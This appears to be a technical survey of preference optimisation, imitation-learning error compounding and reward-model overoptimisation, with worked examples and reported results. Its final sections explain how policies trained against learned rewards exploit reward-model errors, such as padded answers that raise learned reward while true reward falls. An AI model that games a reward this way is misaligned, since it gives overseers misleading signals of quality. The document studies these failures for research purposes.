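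The researchers tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions on many subjects, and RewardBench 2, a set of paired good and bad answers. Some models were trained on part of the benchmark used to test them, and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. These are the overall MMLU-Pro accuracies of the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 25.4% before this training. IPO and DPOP are other modifications of DPO.

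| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO outperformed DPO by 5 percentage points when the training and test questions came from the same source and by 12 points when they came from different sources. In the second setting, DPO lowered the model's accuracy in several subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38% to 33% with DPO but rose to 47% with AuxDPO.

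A separate test measured how often each model scored the better answer in a pair above the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. The gains were larger on unfamiliar data, as expected if misspecification were the cause. But the experiments did not measure misspecification itself, and AuxDPO's extra numbers may also help in other ways, for example by absorbing noisy labels.

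### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods can differ for another reason. If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, the policy trained with RLHF still favours it. In the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, training raised the better answer's share only from 10% to 45%.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if this never happens for any pair in the data. This seems too strong. With unlimited Bradley-Terry data and a fully flexible policy, DPO's loss is also lowest when the log-odds have risen by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, which gives the same 45%. Their condition is better understood as testing whether this shared solution ranks the preferred answer first. They are right that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours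 the worse answer, and that its updates weaken as training continues.

The proposed method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), requires a larger gain over the reference before the loss becomes small. The extra margin is a constant times $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the example this sum is 11.1, so a constant just above 0.018 is enough to raise the better answer's probability above 50%. The margin also pushes the policy further towards answers that annotators preferred by mistake.

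Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CPO had a win rate of 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability, compared with 30.0% for SimPO, the next best method, and 28.9% for DPO. CPO's 90% interval lies just above DPO's but overlaps considerably with SimPO's.

### Preferences that no reward fits

A more flexible policy would solve the problem that AuxDPO addresses, but it would not help if people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model at all. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study this case. Let $f(a,b)$ be the log-odds that people prefer $a$ to $b$. If these log-odds are differences between rewards, then for any three answers

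$$f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) = 0.$$

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer A to C 84% of the time. The table shows the model's best fit for three possible values of the actual A-to-C preference rate, when all three pairs are equally common in the data.

| People prefer A to C | Sum around the triangle | Fitted: A over B | Fitted: A over C |
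|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0 | 70% | 84% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 64% | 76% |
| 30% | 2.54 | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, people's ranking is consistent, but no reward function fits their choices. The last row is a cycle, which can arise even if every individual is consistent. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

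The choice of pairs can hide the problem completely. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, a Bradley-Terry model fits them exactly in all three rows and does well on held-out comparisons of the same pairs. But it predicts that 84% of people prefer A to C, when the true figure may be 30%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* studies what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from preference data without assuming that a reward function produced the preferences.

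Wills and colleagues define triangle-curl as the average squared sum around randomly chosen triangles. It is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences. They prove that DPO's lowest achievable loss exceeds the ideal by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl plus a term for the limits of the model class. A larger network can make that term as small as desired, but it cannot reduce the triangle-curl, which depends only on people's preferences.

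If the true and predicted preferences all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is also at least $\delta^2/6$ times the triangle-curl, so a larger network cannot remove it. With $\delta = 0.1$, the coefficient $\delta^2/6$ is 25 times smaller than the 1/24 in the upper bound, which leaves considerable uncertainty about the actual excess loss. AuxDPO in its theoretical form would not remove this loss either, because it adds a number to each answer's score and so still produces one score per answer.

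DPO's accuracy can also fall short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. Accuracy here means how often training raises the preferred answer's odds relative to the other answer's. Both answers can become less likely while their ratio improves, so high accuracy does not ensure that the policy writes better answers. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real preference data to future work, so the size of the unavoidable loss for human preferences remains unknown.

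## Policies that change the inputs they later face

Expert demonstrations only cover situations that the expert got into. A policy trained on them can get into others, because its own actions help determine what it observes next. Its mistakes can therefore cause a covariate shift that leads to more mistakes. (Optimising a policy against a reward model shifts the reward model's inputs too.)

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that learns from a human driver how to stop at a yellow light. The driver may pay attention to the light and to pedestrians, but nearly always does the same thing as a moment earlier. If the driver changes pedals once every 50 decisions, a policy that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, even on held-out records, but on the road it would never change pedals. A policy that relies heavily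 but not entirely on the previous action may brake once by mistake, then keep braking because its previous action was to brake.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon $T$, the number of steps in the task. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would disagree with the expert in the situations the expert reaches at step $t$. Until its first disagreement, the clone is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that it first disagrees at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, and it can lose up to 1 on each remaining step. If $J$ is the expected total cost and $\varepsilon$ is the average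 of $\varepsilon_t$, then

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100, so even a policy that fails at every step satisfies it.

Actual losses can be smaller and still grow quadratically at first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for a policy that predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The formula applies, for instance, to a policy that should keep repeating one of two symbols but switches with a probability of 1% at each step. After a switch, it repeats the wrong symbol until it switches back. If someone corrected the previous symbol every time, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 1 mistake in 100 steps. Without corrections, it makes an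 average of 0.52 mistakes in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with ordinary cloning. Then, as in VIPER, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the developer retrains on all the data collected so far. After many rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

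To see why this makes growth linear, suppose the final policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the situations that it reaches itself. Imagine that the policy controls the first $t$ steps of a run and the expert controls the rest. Handing over one step earlier changes only the decision at step $t$. If a single wrong action costs at most $u$ when the expert handles everything afterwards, this change matters by at most $u$ times the probability of disagreement at that step. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives

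$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

In the 100-step example, this bound is 1 if $u = 1$. But $u$ can grow with $T$. If a car drives off a cliff, an expert who takes the wheel afterwards cannot help, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

The two bounds also measure $\varepsilon$ on different situations. A small model may match an expert 99% of the time on a clean racing line but much less often in the skids it causes. DAgger stops errors from compounding, but its guarantee still depends on how well the best policy in the class fits the expert on all the situations collected, so the approximation error remains.

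Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A linear controller trained on a person's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped less in handwriting recognition, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of the input, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

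### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the policy class contains the expert's policy and by how much more often the learner visits a situation than the expert does. The largest ratio of the learner's visitation density to the expert's is $C$. The last column of the table uses $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $u = 1$ and, in the middle row, $C = 5$.

| Regime | Class contains the expert's policy? | Density ratio | Bound for cloning | Example |
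|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | Zero once $\varepsilon$ reaches zero | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | At most $C$ | $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$ | 5 |
| Hard | No | Infinite | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |

The bound in the middle row follows from the same step as misspecification amplification. Mistakes can be at most $C$ times as common in the learner's situations as in the expert's, and each adds at most $u$ to the total loss. With DAgger, the bound in both misspecified regimes is 1 if the policy can keep its error rate at 1% in the situations it reaches.

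Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE for the Goldilocks regime. It needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert. It runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the density ratio and reweights the demonstrations. Reweighting changes the policy, and therefore the situations it reaches, so the method has to repeat these steps. The bound becomes $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratio and $\varepsilon$ is now the weighted error rate. In the example, the bound falls from 5 to 1 only if the ratio is accurate and some policy in the class still has an error rate of 1% after reweighting. In the hard regime, ALICE has no demonstrations to reweight in the situations that matter most.

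The usual benchmarks left little room for other methods to outperform cloning. With 25 demonstrations, cloning matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart and scored 3,258 to the expert's 3,554 at controlling a simulated hopping robot. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime and don't represent the problems that robot developers report.

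### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain such failures differently. In their main illustration, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

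*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* added the previous action to the policy's inputs in several control tasks and video games. In Pong, this improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in actual play. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in Grand Theft Auto V, which used perplexity (lower is better) to measure how well the policy predicted the expert.

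| Input | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a lot, but the policy that predicted better clearly did not drive better. To address this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset either by running policies that use different subsets and comparing their rewards, or by asking the expert about situations in which those policies disagree.

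Spencer and colleagues argue that these experiments are not confounded, because the records contain both the previous state and the previous action. Cloning finds the right rule if the model class is rich enough and the data are unlimited and cover every relevant variable and every combination of their values. They therefore blame limited data and misspecification, which can leave a policy's errors concentrated in a few decisions that feedback then makes important. When they repeated some of the failed experiments with better optimisation and different model classes, cloning gave reasonable results. They accept that a cause hidden from the learner, such as an expert's private information, would be a real confounder.

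Their explanation works well for the car that repeats its last action, since a richer model with more data could learn when the driver changes pedals. It works less well for the dashboard light. If the light is on exactly when the driver brakes, no record shows the light on without braking, so neither more records nor a larger network can determine whether the light matters. The requirement that every combination occurs excludes this case by assumption. Showing the driver an image with the light switched on would settle the question, and de Haan and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention.

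Later methods try to make such interventions less demanding or avoid them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with policies that copy the previous action, and its method learns entirely from recorded data. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to find inputs the policy should ignore, without asking the expert for extra labels. It applies this method to two simple control tasks.

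### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

A language model that learns to predict the next token, or word piece, is a behaviour-cloning policy. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. When the model generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens instead of the writer's, which could make quality fall quickly as the text gets longer.

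Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that this need not happen when the class is well-specified and training uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so minimising the total log loss is the same as fitting whole texts by maximum likelihood. With $n$ training texts and $|\Pi|$ candidate models, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

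$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 texts and $\delta = 0.05$, the squared distance is at most 0.0034. If a grader scores whole texts from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most 0.058 below the writers'.

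The result requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with length. If the score is a sum over steps instead of a fixed total, the shortfall can still grow linearly with length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall stayed level or fell slightly in longer tasks, which agrees with the theory. Results for language generation were similar but less clear.

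DAgger has no general advantage over cloning under these conditions if the developer counts whole demonstrations, but it can still require fewer labels. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) describes a version that has the expert label one situation per round and does better than cloning with the same number of labels.

### How misspecification brings the growth back

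The guarantee fails if the class does not contain the true distribution. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, each token follows with certainty from the ones before it, and 1% of texts have an unusual format. The class contains two models:

- Model A is exact on ordinary texts, but gives every correct token in an unusual text a probability of 1/3.
- Model B is exact on unusual texts, but gives one correct token in every ordinary text a probability of 1/3.

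Model A's average log loss per text is $0.01 \times 100 \times \log 3 \approx 1.10$. Model B's is $0.99 \times \log 3 \approx 1.09$, so training selects B. But B gets two-thirds of ordinary texts wrong, which is 66% of all texts, while A fails only on the unusual 1%. If texts had 10 tokens instead of 100, A's loss would be 0.11 and training would select A.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure this effect by the smallest factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ for which an algorithm can guarantee

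$$D_H^2(\hat P, P^*) \le C_{\text{apx}} \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^\pi, P^*) + \text{estimation error}.$$

For texts of $H$ tokens, they obtain these factors, leaving out constants and the dependence on the allowed probability of failure:

| Training method | $C_{\text{apx}}$ |
|---|---|
| Log loss, if no token's probability is more than $W$ times too low | $H\log W$ |
| Log loss without such a limit | Can be infinite |
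| Any sum of losses on single tokens | At least proportional to $H$ |
| The $\rho$-estimator, which compares whole texts | Constant |

The $\rho$-estimator compares two models by the ratio $x$ of the probabilities they give to a whole text. It scores a model against its rival by the average of

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\sqrt{1/x}-1}{\sqrt{1/x}+1},$$

and selects the model whose worst score against any rival is lowest. Since $\tau$ always lies between −1 and 1, no single text can dominate the result. When A faces B, each unusual text adds almost 1 to A's score and each ordinary one subtracts 0.27. The average is about −0.26, so A wins. The training data therefore contain enough information to avoid error growth, but the estimator has to search over pairs of models, the same obstacle that makes disagreement-based regression impractical.

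The lower bound for all single-token losses rules out a general guarantee for next-token objectives, but it does not show that real language models get worse at the rate in the bound. The proof assumes separate parameters at each position, and in its construction the best model's squared distance from the truth is only $2^{-H}$. For 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred times that would still be negligible. The lower bound for ordinary log loss is more worrying because it also applies when the best model's error is large enough to matter.

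Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether some other fast algorithm could do better. They study models that compute each token's probability from a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. For any constant $c > 0$, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor as low as

$$C_{\text{apx}} = e^{(\log \max(d,H))^{1-c}},$$

which grows more slowly than any fixed power of $H$ when $d$ and $H$ are similar in size. A factor of $\sqrt H$ remains possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they can reduce the factor to about $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens together, but the computing time rises steeply with $K$.

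The barrier rests on the assumption that learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, each example is a string of bits labelled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and the task is to find the subset when some of the labels are wrong. According to *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024), the best known algorithm for $n$ bits at a constant noise level takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time, only slightly better than trying every subset. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the problem's hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography, but it remains unproved. The barrier doesn't cover distillation in which the student can see the teacher's probability for each token.

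### Imitating an expert one cannot match

A policy that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour will make some mistakes, and demonstrations alone may not show which ones are serious. Suppose an expert robot crosses a gap on a narrow beam. The learner falls off the beam 80% of the time but could safely use a wide bridge nearby. Cloning trains it to take the beam because the expert did. The learner has to practise to discover that the bridge is better for it.

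Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which repeatedly looks for a reward function under which the expert does much better than the learner, then trains the learner through practice to do well on it. To save computation, earlier methods started practice runs from situations in the expert's demonstrations. This can waste computation if the learner could never reach those situations. A humanoid robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole but be unable to insert it without a sense of touch.

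They prove that starting from the expert's situations still avoids quadratic growth if the policy class can make nearly the best local improvements there, whatever the reward. When it cannot, they recommend adding starting points from other data, such as a robot's unstructured play or less skilled demonstrations. The benefit depends on how well these starting points cover the situations that the learner's best achievable policy visits. In simulated control and walking tasks with several kinds of misspecification, better coverage improved performance.

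### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The quadratic bound depends on $\varepsilon$, the rate at which the clone's action differs from the expert's. This works for discrete actions such as tokens or button presses. But if the expert turns a steering wheel by 3 degrees and the clone turns it by 3.01, that counts as a disagreement, so $\varepsilon$ may be 1 even for an excellent clone. A bound for continuous actions has to depend on the size of the errors, which can grow much faster than quadratically. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

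*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that error can grow exponentially even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away quickly both with the expert in control and with no control. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. Applying no control would be safe in both systems but would not match the demonstrations. A smooth, deterministic policy that does match them makes at least one system unstable.

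In a simulation of such a system, taking random actions or no action eventually did better than every learned policy. Errors compounded severely under ordinary behavior cloning. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time helped further. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent this compounding even with ordinary cloning. But if disturbances grow without control, no algorithm that learns only from demonstrations can guarantee in general that errors won't grow exponentially.

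### What recent robot experiments found

Robot developers often make a policy predict a sequence of actions and execute several of them before it observes the scene again. A common explanation for why this works is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this against another explanation, that the expert the policy imitates remembers things the policy cannot see. Most such policies receive only the last one or two camera frames, so a policy imitating a person who pauses cannot tell how long it has paused.

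Researchers programmed two experts for a simulated task of screwing a leg onto a table. The first acted only on what the policy could see, while the second also had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements. Policies trained on the first expert generally did best when they made a new observation after every action. Those trained on the second expert or on human demonstrations did best when they executed several actions at a time.

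Compounding errors still mattered when data were scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the expert without memory did best when it executed four actions at a time. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions changed only slightly. Zeng and colleagues also ran three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person chooses where the expert should take over, adding 40 corrections per round. The corrections mostly fixed basic errors such as missed insertions, but they did not stop policies from hovering or repeatedly aligning the leg, because they came from an expert with the same hidden memory.

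Giving the policy more history reduced this problem. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of attempts. The best two-frame policy executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. On two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding paper into a tight bag, increasing the history from two frames to eight raised the success rate and reduced the best number of actions to execute at a time from eight to two, although each setting had only 20 trials.

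By contrast, more history made the policy worse in the driving experiments that de Haan and colleagues cite. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Long-history policies trained on only 200 demonstrations from the expert with hidden memory still did worse when they executed fewer than four actions at a time, which is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data. The network design may also have helped the long-history policies, since in several of these tasks Zeng and colleagues processed recent and older frames separately and sometimes hid the recent ones during training.

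## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

Training a policy against a reward model changes the reward model's inputs. Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons between answers from an early version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them. This makes the covariate shift more harmful than a random one.

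Suppose a policy gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good answers 9.9% of the time, and answers padded with repetition 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is right about the first two kinds but gives padded answers a reward of 2. RLHF with penalty strength $\beta$ then produces these policies:

| $\beta$ | Good answers | Padded answers | Learned reward | True reward |
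|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 1/4 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 1/6 | 20% | 80% | 1.79 | −0.60 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks and then falls below its starting value. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.009 on the original policy's answers but 7.2 in the last row, where padded answers are 800 times as common.

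### The gold-model experiments

Measuring this effect with human judges would take very many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

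They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

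Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length even when extra length no longer helps. Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than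 the increase in score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A policy can therefore overoptimise its training comparisons even without a separate reward model.

More comparisons allow more optimisation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

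$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log M$. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold scores, but plain $\log M$ did almost as well and sometimes slightly better. The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples, so the result still needs testing on trained policies.

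### Low test error and high regret

A policy's regret is the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best achievable. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error in the reward model guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

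The results are compatible because the error that counts as "sufficiently low" depends on the data. In the example, a mean squared error below about 0.004 would guarantee that the reward model gives good answers the highest score. If only one in a million of the original answers were padded, the same guarantee would require an error below 0.000004. A developer who measures an error of 0.001 has the guarantee in the first case but not in the second.

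How much the error can grow depends on how well the training data cover the new policy's answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's average learned reward $\hat r$ and its average true reward $r^*$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \le C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]},$$

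where $w$ is the density ratio between the policy's answers and the training answers. In the example, $C$ is 4.3 at $\beta = 1/3$, which gives a bound of 0.41, and the actual gap is 0.37. At $\beta = 1/6$, $C$ is 25, and the bound and the gap are both about 2.4. The bound is nearly exact there because all of the reward model's error is in the answers that training made common. $C$ also increases if users' prompts differ from the prompts in the comparisons.

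### Why a penalty for leaving the reference policy is not a cure

The KL penalty in RLHF does not correct the learned reward. At $\beta = 1/3$, the policy in the example has a KL divergence of 1.36 from the reference and a true reward of 0.48. With a correct reward model, a policy with the same KL divergence could earn 0.80. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) likewise describes the penalty as restricting the optimisation of a flawed reward without changing it.

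A small KL divergence does not ensure good coverage either. If a policy moves 5% of its probability to an answer that previously had a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is only 0.49, less than that of best-of-4 sampling. But $C$ is then about 50, so a reward model's typical error could grow fiftyfold. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove that the error-regret mismatch can persist under KL regularisation. A plain-language summary of the paper attributes this mismatch to training examples that miss important scenarios.

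Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the objective instead, to minimise the policy's largest possible regret over all sets of rewards within a certain distance of the learned ones. Suppose two answers have learned rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the errors in these rewards could total as much as 1. A policy that always gives the first answer could have a regret of 0.8, because the second might really be worth 1.8. Giving the first answer 60% of the time limits the regret to 0.48.

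Maximising the worst-case reward would split evenly between the answers here, regardless of which scored higher. A method of this kind also did badly in the experiments, where its highest gold score was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) and 1.43 for the regret-based method.

### Correcting the reward model for the new policy

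*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), describes overoptimisation as covariate shift under model misspecification. They assume that no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary training therefore converges to the model in the class that best fits preferences over the initial policy's answers, which is usually not the best one for a later policy's answers.

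Importance weighting is the obvious remedy, and here developers can calculate the density ratio instead of estimating it, because language models assign a probability to every answer. For a comparison between a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to prompt $x$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

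The probability that people prefer $y_w$ is the same under both policies, so it cancels. In principle, the developer should retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, but this would be far too expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead work in rounds:

1. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 generated answers.
2. Calculate a weight for each of the original comparisons and retrain the reward model with these weights.
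3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
4. Reset the optimiser and PPO's value function, then start the next round.

The method needs no new human labels. Three rounds took 653 minutes in one experiment, compared with 549 for standard training.

They tested it mainly on summarising Reddit posts, with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters as the judge. The win rate is the share of posts for which the judge preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. For Pythia 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, the average win rate over three random seeds rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6% with three rounds of the new method. DPO reached 43.7%. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%, although this was a single run. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 percentage points.

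### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The method makes several changes, so Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on the summarisation task, using Pythia 1B and one random seed.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Reset the optimiser and value function | 60.0% |
| Change the reference policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

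Changing only the reference policy accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 percentage points gained. That change loosens the KL penalty, which seems to have been too tight, since reducing its strength from 0.05 to 0.03 also improved PPO. However, none of the penalty strengths tested brought PPO up to the level of the full method.

The other 4.2 points need not come from the weights. No run retrained the reward model with equal weights, so retraining itself may have helped. For instance, a new reward model may overrate different answers from the old one, which would stop the policy from exploiting the same errors throughout training. The difference could also be partly chance, because win rates in the main experiment had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points across seeds.

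The weights themselves were almost equal. Exact density ratios are impractical for long answers because they multiply over tokens. If two answers have 50 tokens each and every token becomes 1.5 times as likely, the ratio is about $4 \times 10^{17}$, and this one comparison would dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of $e^{100}$ into

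$$(e^{100})^{0.001} = e^{0.1} \approx 1.1.$$

The main experiments also compared the new policy with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. After flattening, no weight could exceed $10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$, and even a ratio of $e^{-100}$ gave a weight of about 0.9. If half the comparisons had a weight of 0.9 and the rest a weight of 1, the reward model would be fitting nearly the same data as before. By the usual rule of thumb, 10,000 such comparisons are equivalent to about 9,970 equally weighted ones.

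Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent by arguing that it gives roughly the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. But their chatbot answers have 106 tokens each, so taking that mean over both answers would need an exponent of about 0.005, five times the one they use.

They also tried stronger weights without using the mixture:

| Exponent | Weight for a ratio of $e^{100}$ | Win rate after two rounds |
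|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
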